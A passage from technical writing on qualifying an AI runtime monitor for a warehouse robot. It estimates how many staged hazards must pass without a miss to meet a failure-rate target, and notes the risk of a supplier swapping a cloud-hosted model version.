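Some engineers would accept statistical evidence if the setting is narrow enough. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) analyzes a warehouse robot under stated conditions: a structured indoor layout, speeds of up to 2 m/s, and a laser scanner that covers 360° thirty times a second. The analysis looks for unsafe actions that can occur even when no component has broken. In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins proposes combining conventional safety engineering and assurance of the AI in a single safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

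Narrow conditions help most with the first two links. Engineers can fix the lighting and the camera height, and they can stage the spills that this particular warehouse could have. How much testing they need depends on how often the hazard occurs and how much harm a miss does. Take one harmful failure per million hours as a target, borrowed from performance level d for comparison only:

| What the monitor must catch | How often it occurs | Misses that cause an injury | Hazards to stage without a miss |
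|---|---|---|---|
| Spills | 0.03 per hour | All | 90,000 |
| Spills | 0.03 per hour | 1 in 100 | 900 |
| People in the robot's path | 10 per hour | 1 in 100 | 300,000 |

A robot maker could realistically run 900 staged spills, but not 300,000 independent encounters with people. Statistical qualification is therefore most plausible for rare hazards that seldom injure anyone, while the scanner remains responsible for stopping the robot for people. Even the figure of 900 depends on knowing that only one miss in 100 leads to an injury. It also makes no allowance for late answers or unsuitable fallbacks, which count against the same target.

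The result also applies only to the monitor and the building that the engineers tested. If the model runs in the cloud, the supplier could replace the qualified monitor at any time unless the warehouse operator has a contract that locks the model version.
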